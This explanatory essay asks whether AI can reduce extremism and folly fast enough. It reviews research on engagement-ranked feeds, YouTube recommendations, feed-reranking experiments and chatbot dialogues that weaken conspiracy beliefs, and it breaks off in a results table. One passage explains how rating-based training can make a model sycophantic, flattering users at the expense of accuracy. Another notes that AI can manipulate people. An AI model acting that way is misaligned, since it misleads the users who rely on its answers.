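# Can advanced AI reduce extremism and human folly, and can it do so as fast as AI grows in power?

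## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make human judgement better or worse. People already ask AI systems for facts, arguments and advice. Some researchers hope that better systems will give people truer beliefs, make them hate each other less and help them make wiser collective decisions. Others expect ordinary human failings to undermine how people use and supervise AI before it can help in these ways. The question is therefore whether AI can reduce extremism and folly, and whether it can do so as fast as it grows in power.

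The second question reflects a worry older than AI, that people gain power faster than the wisdom to use it. Albert Einstein wrote in a May 1946 telegram, reproduced on the reference site Today in Science History, that the power of the atom "has changed everything save our modes of thinking". The writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov complained that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom", a line the site's *Isaac Asimov Quotes on Knowledge* traces to a 1988 source. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applied the worry to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" soon and doubts that its political and social systems are mature enough to wield it, though he thinks the odds of coming through are good.

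AI sharpens the worry because it might add judgement as well as power. Unlike an atomic bomb, a system that can write software can also check a minister's statistics or explain why the other party's voters think as they do. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI could improve people's grasp of the truth more than any earlier tool, but that this "will not happen by default".

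### The two arguments

The hopeful argument runs from better information to better choices:

1. AI systems can find, check and explain what is true more cheaply than people can unaided.
2. People will use the systems that deserve trust, and will trust them about as far as they deserve.
3. Better information and advice will give people truer beliefs and make them less hostile to their opponents.
4. Groups whose members hold truer beliefs will make better collective choices, including choices about AI.

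The research group Forethought argues that AI could make it easier to establish the truth, because AI systems will think faster and at lower cost than people and can spread knowledge now held mainly by experts. It imagines notes on misleading content across the web, software that highlights loaded language, and a public record of how often any politician or company has been right. Researchers call this work "AI for epistemics," meaning tools intended to help people and groups find out what is true and reason well about it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds that AI agents could protect people by flagging errors in political speech as they occur, or by helping the less informed side in high-stakes dealings.

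The later steps need more from people. One reader, commenting on the Forethought essay, suggested that motivation may be most of the problem. People who feel threatened tend to fall back on "tribal cognition", in which a belief serves mainly to show whose side they are on, and a fact-checker does little to help someone who does not want to know the facts. The third premise also combines two claims, and one can be true without the other, since a person may drop a false belief about opponents and still loathe them. Collective choice can fail even when governments agree on every fact about a shared danger, because each may wait for another to pay for dealing with it.

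The doubtful argument starts from the people:

1. People and institutions make predictable errors of judgement, and some people hold extremist aims.
2. These failings lead people to use AI badly.
3. They lead developers and governments to choose bad values for AI systems.
4. They weaken oversight, meaning the checking, correcting and restraining of AI systems by people and institutions.
5. The damage arrives before AI has done much to improve anyone's judgement.

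People can misuse AI without bad intent. Yang and colleagues write that AI could damage judgement by persuading and manipulating people, by doing their thinking for them, and by creating feedback loops that narrow the range of ideas in circulation. Forethought adds that AI may make the world change too fast for people to understand, even with good tools. It also expects deliberate abuse, such as mass propaganda and surveillance that makes people afraid to think aloud, but points out that motivated reasoning could do much of the harm by itself. For example, a company might train a system to increase its profits without admitting to itself how that affects the answers.

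The choice of values is a separate danger, because an AI system can work exactly as its owner wishes and still do terrible things. Researchers call a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or group directing it wants. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of an intent-aligned system controlled by someone like Stalin. Oversight can also fail less noticeably, for instance when a confident manager approves AI-written work that nobody has read.

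Hardly anyone disputes that people err. The argument for doubt depends mostly on its last premise, which is about timing. Without that premise, human failings would be a problem that AI would eventually fix.

Both arguments can be partly right. Chatbots might correct the errors of people who ask them honest questions while a government uses the same models for propaganda. Forethought thinks the overall result could go either way, because early gains and early losses both tend to compound. Good tools make it easier to recognise the next good tool, while people with a distorted picture of the world often already have a reason to dismiss anyone who corrects them. Forethought's example is Scientology, which presents psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy.

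### Extremism, radicalisation, polarisation and folly

Extremism here means support for an ideology that rejects the equal standing of others and accepts coercion or violence to prevail. Official definitions can be narrower. The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024) covers the "promotion or advancement" of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance, where the aim is to destroy other people's rights, to overturn liberal democracy or to help others do either. Merely holding a belief does not count. That is a sensible rule for a state deciding whom to fund or meet. For the present question beliefs have to count, since they are what a conversation with an AI system might change. (Ideological fanaticism is narrower again: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and willingness to use any means, all held together.)

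Radicalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold extremist views or to accept violence for them. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe opinion and action as two separate pyramids, rejecting the idea that people move steadily from opinion to attack. At the base of the opinion pyramid are people who do not care about a cause, followed by those who sympathise with it, those who justify violence for it, and those who feel a personal duty to fight. At the base of the action pyramid are the inactive, followed by legal activists, people who break the law, and terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels in both pyramids.

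McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. Jihadist militants there numbered perhaps in the hundreds. The ratio is rough and would change with the wording of the poll question, and the review leaves out right-wing and left-wing terrorism. But the gap is about a hundredfold, so even a large error would leave many more people holding radical ideas than acting on them.

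Some people also join a violent group without first holding radical ideas, out of love for a friend or for status or revenge. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) note that a person can become a terrorist without any earlier activism. So an AI tool that lowered support for violence in a survey might prevent few attacks, and an AI system that changed no one's opinions could still greatly increase the risk of an attack by giving a would-be attacker the means.

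Polarisation comes in two kinds, and neither is in itself extremism. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' positions on policy. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Two neighbours who want top tax rates of 38% and 42% barely disagree, yet each may think the other's party is full of liars and dread a relative marrying one of its supporters. Two old friends may want opposite laws on abortion and still trust each other with their house keys. A tool that brings policy positions closer may therefore leave the dislike unchanged, and a study that measures only one kind of polarisation cannot show what happened to the other.

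Human folly here means predictable errors of judgement by people and institutions. It includes failure to act on shared interests, overconfidence, tribalism, and motivated reasoning (arguing towards the conclusion one already wants). *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the last three as traits that nearly everyone has to some degree and that fanatics carry to extremes. A cure for folly would therefore have to work on the people who build, buy and regulate AI as well as on the people they worry about.

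### How a language model learns what to say

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Such a model uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the numbers after its predictions to make the correct word slightly more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text, sensible or vile. This stage rewards resemblance to what people have written, which is only loosely connected with truth.

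Developers then turn the model into an assistant, in large part through human ratings. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a second model that gives every answer a score, *r*. In the usual version, the scores have to fit this rule:

$$P(\text{rater prefers A to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Raters are equally likely to prefer either answer when the scores are equal, and they prefer answer A about 73% of the time when it scores one point higher. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

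But the score measures what raters like. They mostly prefer accurate answers when they can tell which answers are right; otherwise, they judge by other qualities. If raters prefer a flattering answer to an equally accurate plain one 73% of the time, flattery adds one point to the score, and training reinforces it as much as a point earned for being correct. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* raises the same concern about conceptual questions, where people struggle to tell whether an answer has clarified anything or merely satisfied them. Training on their approval could produce systems that are persuasive rather than truthful.

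Some tasks give an AI system in training a better feedback signal, meaning better information about whether its answer was good. A computer program, for example, either passes its tests or fails them, no matter who checks. Forethought attributes part of AI's strength at coding to this kind of feedback. There is no comparable test for whether a foreign policy is wise.

### How to read an experiment

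Suppose that people who talk politics with a chatbot are less hostile to their opponents than people who do not. The chatbot may have calmed them, or calmer people may be more likely to talk to it. Researchers can separate these explanations with a randomised experiment, which assigns people by chance either to the conversation or to a comparison task, such as a chat about gardening. With enough people, the two groups will be similar in age, temper, party and everything else, so a clear difference afterwards very likely comes from the conversation.

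In an invented example, two thousand people take part, half in each group, and afterwards rate their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. The gardening group averages 30 and the politics group 34, so the effect is 4 points. Whether that is large depends on how much people's scores vary anyway. The standard deviation measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance of a person's score from the average. If it is 20 here, the effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers call this a standardised effect and use it to compare studies that have different scales. With bell-shaped scores, the average person in the politics group would be warmer towards the opposing party than about 58% of the gardening group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That shift is real but too small to notice by meeting the people. Chance also affects the group averages, so with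 groups of this size the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 6 points.

Percentage points are simpler. If 40% of one group and 36% of the other endorse a false claim, the difference is 4 percentage points. The second figure is also 10% lower than the first, because 4 is a tenth of 40, and headlines may well use that larger number. Many researchers also say "percentage points" for steps on a 0-to-100 scale, so a shift of 4 points in average warmth does not mean that 4% of people changed sides.

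Even a well-designed experiment measures only the average effect on its participants during the period researchers followed them. Researchers cannot tell from that average what would happen if everybody used the chatbot for years, or if a rival group released one that argued the opposite.

### What "keeping pace" means

AI can improve a society's judgement only if useful tools exist, people use them and trust them to the right degree, and institutions act on what they learn.

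Building the tools may be the easy part. According to Forethought's April 2026 essay, model quality was the main obstacle two years earlier, but by 2026 many useful tools were possible that nobody had yet put in the effort to build. As AI takes over more of that effort, a strong tool could be built quickly once somebody pays for the computing. The timing is still uncertain, and in *Project ideas* Finnveden doubts we can assume that AI will be able to analyse the hardest policy questions before it has the abilities that make those questions urgent.

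Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* treats spreading AI-discovered information, and building appropriate trust in it, as a separate job from making AI better at finding the truth. People can trust a tool too much as well as too little. A mediocre tool that arrives early may win so many loyal users that a better one never replaces it. Download figures are therefore weak evidence that people trust a tool appropriately. The better test is whether they rely on it more when it is right than when it is wrong.

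Institutions are probably the slowest of all. At a meeting in Princeton in January 1946, somebody asked Einstein why people who could discover the structure of the atom could not find the political means to control it. As a fellow participant later recalled, he answered that "politics is more difficult than physics". Forethought argues that people and institutions do adapt to new ways of informing and deceiving, but at human speed, while AI changes their surroundings much faster. Slow adaptation need not be disastrous if a tool favours honest people from the start. Forethought thinks that tracing where a claim came from may be such a tool, because the trail is hard to fake.

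A full answer has to compare these three clocks with the growth of AI. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI more capable than Nobel laureates across most fields could be one or two years away, or considerably further off. In a hypothetical case, a reliable political fact-checker exists in 2027, most voters use it sensibly by 2031, and parliaments give it real weight by 2035. If the most consequential decisions about AI fall in 2029, the tool will be ready in time, but most voters will not yet be using it sensibly and parliaments will not yet be giving it real weight.

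## Does social media radicalise people, and can a different feed undo it?

Social media offers a partial test of both arguments. For years, software trained on people's reactions has chosen much of what they read and watch, and critics blame it for spreading extremism and hatred. More recently, researchers have used language models to build feeds meant to reduce both.

### How an engagement-ranked feed works

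A feed is the list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook or X (formerly Twitter). The simplest kind is chronological, with the newest posts from accounts the user follows at the top. Most large platforms instead rank posts by expected engagement, meaning clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The process has roughly five steps:

1. The platform collects posts that it could show, often including some from accounts the user does not follow.
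2. A statistical model predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, like it, share it or keep watching, judging by what this person and similar people did before.
3. The platform combines the predictions into one score per post, and may count a share or comment for more than a click.
4. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.
5. The platform records how the user reacts and uses the record for its next predictions.

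No step mentions politics. Hostile posts may still rise, either because they draw more reactions or because the people who like them react more often. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, studied what happens when people with strong views react more often. In their model, users see a list of ten news stories about the same event, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each user clicks on one story and may then like or share it. The chance of a click on story *n* is

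$$P(\text{click on } n) = \frac{\beta^{N-r_n}\,C_n}{\sum_{m}\beta^{N-r_m}\,C_m}$$

where *N* is the number of stories, *r* is a story's position in the list, β measures how much a higher position helps, and *C* is how strongly people with the user's leaning favour stories of that slant. Each click adds one point to a story's popularity, a like or share adds a bonus, and the most popular stories go to the top. The list can also be personalised, so that left-wing, centrist and right-wing users each have their own ranking, which ignores what the other groups choose.

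The researchers estimated these numbers from the choices of 432 Americans. β was 1.09, so, other things being equal, people were about 9% more likely to click a story than the one directly below it, and about 2.2 times as likely to click the top story of ten as the bottom one. People at either end of the spectrum said they would like or share about half of the stories they opened, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

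That gap matters once sharing earns a bonus, which was 100 points in the setting the researchers tested. A click by a strong partisan, who shares half of what they open, then adds 51 points on average (1 + 100 × 0.5), while a click by a milder person, who shares 35%, adds 36. Strong partisans' clicks therefore count about 1.4 times as much. Their favourites move up, milder people on the same side click on them because they are near the top, and those clicks push them up further.

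Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed with each participant's choices. With personalised lists and the sharing bonus, left-wing and right-wing users clicked on the most partisan stories from their own side about 20% more often than with a common list based on clicks alone. Their clicks on centrist stories fell by 15–20%.

This is good evidence that a feedback loop can favour partisan material without anybody intending it. But the researchers recorded clicks and did not measure beliefs, and they tested personalisation and the sharing bonus only together. Their "extreme" category also includes outlets that the rating site Ground News labels simply "left" or "right", which is very different from supporting violence.

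Experiments with real posts support this. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) found that Twitter's engagement ranking showed people more posts that attacked the other side in emotional terms than a chronological feed did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted made the posts people saw less angry, but it may also have shown them more from their own side.

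Bluesky, a smaller network with an open design, let researchers build the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 American users around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-ranked one raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, yet they did not post, like or share differently. The lack of change in their behaviour is a reason for caution about laboratory findings. In *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, a set of four studies with 7,295 people in a simulated network, engagement ranking made moralised, emotional posts seem more normal than they were, and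 people who thought them normal were more willing to write such posts themselves.

### Did YouTube lead ordinary viewers to extremism?

Critics' most famous accusation is that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole", in which someone watches an ordinary political video, accepts a recommendation for a slightly more extreme one, and after many such steps ends up among white nationalists. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) repeats the charge that the site is "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century" and reports that its algorithm recommends almost 70% of what people watch there. That figure doesn't show that the recommendations radicalise people, since they may lead to cooking videos or to something the viewer would have looked for anyway.

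Researchers first tested the claim that social media radicalises people by running audits, in which they follow recommendations by a fixed rule, usually with automated accounts, and record where the recommendations lead. According to *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, six of seven studies of extremist material implicated the recommender. In one of them, two clicks led from a video made to counter extremism to an extremist one. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes a large audit in which "alt-right" channels and similar but milder ones increasingly shared the same audience. People may well have moved from the milder channels to the harsher ones, but we can't tell from a shared audience whether recommendations moved them.

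An audit can show that recommendations lead to more extreme videos, but not that people follow them. The increase in extremity may also be small. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, researchers gave automated accounts a political history and then followed the recommendations, scoring each video from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). Over the course of the recommendations, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very right-wing accounts and fell from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very left-wing ones. The shift was statistically significant but tiny, and those accounts mostly got more of what they had already been watching.

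Studies of real viewers suggest that most people who watch extremist channels seek them out. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and surveyed them. According to the University of Exeter's *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*, a small group with high gender and racial resentment did most of the viewing. They subscribed to the channels or followed links to them from elsewhere. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed them. A recommendation years earlier could still have led someone to subscribe, as Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

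To separate the recommender from the viewer, one has to know what the same person would have watched without it. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, found a clever way to approximate this. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same record of all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The other three followed only recommendations, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. The researchers then calculated

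$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the person's own viewing} - \text{partisanship of recommended viewing}$$

This number would be negative if the recommender pulled people towards extremes. It was positive under all three rules, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material, who would have watched milder videos if they had blindly followed the recommendations. After an account switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions essentially disappeared from its sidebar within about 30 videos but lingered on its homepage.

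This could understate YouTube's influence in two ways. Recommendations had partly guided the real viewing used as the comparison, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the method treats as the viewer's own. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, before Hosseinmardi and colleagues or Chen and colleagues collected their data, so the early critics may have been describing a worse system. *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020) reports that the site had cut its promotion of conspiracy videos, but warns that totals hide large differences between users' experiences and that radicalisation concerns only a fraction of users.

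YouTube has over 250 million active users in the United States. If recommendations radicalised one in 10,000 of them, that would be over 25,000 people, yet a study of 1,181 viewers would most likely include none of them. The research gives good grounds for rejecting the rabbit hole as a common experience on YouTube since 2019. But it provides little evidence about rare cases, which could still matter because very few people become terrorists.

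### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

YouTube studies mostly record what people watch. To find out whether a feed changes their views, researchers have to change the feed and ask them what they think.

The largest attempt took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. Guess and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each platform and moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. Related experiments removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. People on the chronological feed saw a different mix of political content and used the platforms less. But none of the experiments detectably changed polarisation or other political attitudes, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

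*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that feed algorithms do matter to politics. The researchers ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation, paying users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could compare the effect of turning the algorithm off with the effect of turning it on.

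Turning off the algorithmic feed had no measurable effect on people's politics, as on Facebook, but turning it on moved them to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An index of all the policy and news questions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, which would put the average switcher to the right of about 55% of the people who stayed.

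The explanation seems to be whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more conservative posts, many more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to it began following conservative activists, and would still see those accounts if they later returned to a chronological feed. By the end of the study, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning off the algorithm for a long-standing user therefore leaves much of its effect in place.

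This is persuasive, but the people who had picked the chronological feed were a minority who had gone out of their way to change a setting. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but people who like to control their own feed may also react differently when they lose that control. The result also does not show radicalisation, since giving priority to immigration and inflation is an ordinary political opinion. The experiment found no effect on affective polarisation in either direction.

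The Facebook and X experiments therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that turning an algorithm off had no effect, and neither changed how much people disliked the other party. That dislike builds up over decades, so a few weeks or months may be too short to change it, whereas opinions about a current court case are easier to change. A chronological feed is also poorly targeted, since it changes hundreds of things about what people see and only some of them concern hostility.

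Timing also affects the results, in ways that are hard to predict. In the last weeks of a campaign people hear about politics everywhere, which may mask the effect of a change in one app, yet on Bluesky the feed's effect on content grew after the vote. Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers. Leaving a platform may reduce polarisation more than changing its feed does. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, as one would expect if much of the influence comes from the accounts people follow.

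All of these experiments share a limitation that adding participants would not fix. They change the feed for a few thousand people while everyone else's stays the same. If engagement ranking has led politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, both the treated group and the comparison group read those posts, so comparing the two groups would not reveal that effect.

### From posts to attacks

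None of this evidence is directly about violence. An experiment that might cause violence would be unethical, so researchers have to look for unplanned events that resemble such an experiment.

The best-known example is *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), a study of attacks on refugees in Germany by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz. In weeks when more anti-refugee material appeared on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a right-wing populist party, attacks rose more in towns with heavier social media use. Those towns might just have been more hostile and reacted more strongly to the news, so Müller and Schwarz also looked at major Facebook and internet outages. During the outages, the link between posts and attacks disappeared.

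The outages make this evidence much stronger than a plain correlation, because technical faults are unrelated to local attitudes towards refugees. It is still weaker than a randomised trial, because outages are few and the study links attacks to places without showing what any attacker had read. The study also covers Facebook as a whole, including private groups and messages between friends, so it does not show whether a different feed ranking would have prevented any attacks.

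The finding is more consistent with the null results on opinion than it first appears. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that opinion and action can change independently, so a social network may persuade almost nobody and still help a few people who already hate refugees to find each other or choose when to act.

### Using a language model to calm a feed

Earlier attempts to improve feeds relied on crude criteria such as the time of a post or the politics of its source, whereas a language model can assess the post's content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used one in an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. They described it first in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and then in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

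Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. The model checked each political post for eight features, including hatred of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence, and flagged any post with at least four. These posts made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added more of them for a week, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

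A total of 1,256 people completed the experiment. Compared with their respective comparison groups, people who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are only just statistically significant, and the warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to about 4 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow people beyond that survey, so the warmth may have faded too.

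The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for much longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, X and Reddit at once, from September 2024 to February 2025, with 9,386 participants. To recruit them, the team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. By the final survey, participants had used their new feeds for roughly three to four months.

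The table shows each ranker's effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations, and on minutes of active use per day. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect on polarisation.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.37 | +0.48 |
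| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, much as X's Community Notes looks for agreement across divides | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.38 | +0.19 |

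Taken together, the rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, so the average person with a new feed would be less polarised than about 51% of the comparison group. On the feeling thermometer, people had rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other. That gap shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own side. Stray and colleagues equate the 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of the usual rise in American polarisation, but this makes the effect sound bigger than it is, because the usual rise is only about 0.6 degrees a year.

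The results seem most likely to reflect a small but real effect. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If these were independent and nothing had worked, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one crossed the threshold for statistical significance by luck, and the thermometer gap alone falls short of that threshold. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and the size of the effect is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the study was too small to tell the rankers apart, so their order means little.

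The null results matter more for extremism. The new feeds did not detectably change empathy for the other party, well-being, knowledge of the news or beliefs about how violent opponents are. Support for partisan violence did not fall. It rose by an estimated 0.02 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of at most about 0.015. Few participants were probably close to violence to begin with, so this does not prove that no feed could help. But slightly warmer feelings towards the other party did not come with less tolerance of violence, at least within a few months.

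Even people whose feeds contained extra news became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Improving accuracy may require a ranking algorithm designed for that purpose. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* reports an experiment in which an "intelligence" ranking improved people's factual judgements compared with random and engagement-based ranking. A separate ranking designed to bridge divides brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases.

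Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform made the change for everyone. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on phones, and it could not give politicians a reason to write calmer posts. Larger effects are plausible, but nobody has tested a platform-wide change. Writers could also learn to express the same hostility in the compassionate style that the ranker promotes.

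### Would platforms use such a ranker?

Platforms mostly earn money from attention, so the first thing an executive would ask is what a calmer feed costs. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They also found that their flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts did, which suggests that a platform could demote the worst of them cheaply. (Political posts as a whole did draw more than other posts.)

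The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which had more participants and ran longer, did find that active use fell on two platforms, by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, though it rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues present these figures as averages over all five rankers, but their figures for the two "bridging" rankers alone are almost identical, so the averages may describe only those two. Relative to participants' average use, the changes are a fall of about 7% on Facebook and a rise of about 11% on X. Across all three platforms, use fell by about 2%, which could be chance.

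A 7% loss would be hard to justify inside Facebook. The change looks easier to justify at X, where the calmer ranking also seems to have been better for business. If so, X's existing algorithm was not maximising the time people spent on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects of X's feed depend on its owner's preferences, and an owner may care about things other than revenue.

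It is also unclear whether a different feed would make users happier. On Bluesky, the researchers' alternative feed limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts, and after the election its users reported enjoying the platform more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suspect that those rankers added unpleasant material or displaced posts from accounts people followed.

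Users could change their feeds without the platforms' cooperation. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) presents the reranking extension as a way for individuals to take more control of what they see. But many of the 17,095 people who installed the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's extension soon removed it, even though the researchers had promised to pay them for later surveys. The people who most need a calmer feed are presumably the least likely to install such an extension.

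A platform that adopted the technology could also use it to increase hostility. Piccardi and colleagues had to remove 91% of the flagged posts to warm people by about two degrees. They cooled people by about the same amount by adding roughly 11 such posts a day, which raised exposure by only 23%. The comparison is loose, because the two halves of the experiment used different methods and the added posts all matched the reader's own politics. Still, it suggests that making a feed more hostile takes less effort than calming it. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few users would know to object.

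## Can a conversation with AI weaken a conspiracy or extremist belief?

A feed influences people indirectly, by changing what they see. A chatbot can ask someone why they believe something and respond to those particular reasons, and it can do this with thousands of people at once. Psychologists have tested this approach mainly on conspiracy beliefs, which are beliefs, contrary to the available evidence, that powerful people secretly arranged an important event. Such beliefs seemed hard to change because earlier attempts to correct them had mostly had modest effects, and many researchers thought people held them to feel in control or to show loyalty to a group, in which case facts would do little.

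### How the debunking experiments work

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reported two experiments with 2,190 American believers. The procedure was much the same in both:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory that they find credible, then explains what evidence or events convinced them.
2. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condenses the answer into a one-sentence statement of the belief.
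3. The participant rates their confidence in that statement from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true").
4. Chance decides whether the participant talks with the model about the theory or about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. For conversations about the theory, the researchers give the model the participant's reasons and rating and tell it to argue them out of the belief.
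5. After three rounds, which take about eight minutes, the participant rates the same statement again.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers excluded anyone whose first rating was below 50, since those people didn't really hold the belief.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the comparison group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers surveyed the first group again after ten days and after two months, ratings had hardly changed since the conversation. Fourteen percent did not answer the follow-up, but the effect was still 12.7 points even assuming that all of them had returned to their original belief. Confidence in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories also dropped by about 3 points, while it rose slightly in the comparison group.

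The model seems to have produced these changes without deception. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control experiments. Their belief did not detectably fall, but they were too few to conclude much.

The effects were 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, whereas the new feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarisation by 0.027. This comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage. The chatbot experiments admitted only believers, so the first ratings all lie in the upper half of the scale and vary less than they would in the general public. Dividing by that smaller standard deviation makes any change look larger. The participants were also rating the same statement that the model had just spent eight minutes arguing against. A feed experiment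 tries to change how people feel about half the country, which is harder.

### Which part of the conversation does the work?

People may report less belief in a theory after a chat like this for reasons other than the facts. They may defer to a machine they think is neutral, warm to it because it is polite, or give in after repeated argument. They may also lower their rating because they concede that one piece of their evidence was wrong, while still believing the theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American believers. Study 1 used GPT-4, and Study 2 used the newer GPT-5.2.

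| Study | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participant's own evidence left out of the rated statement | 13.3 |
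| 1 | Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | Model told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
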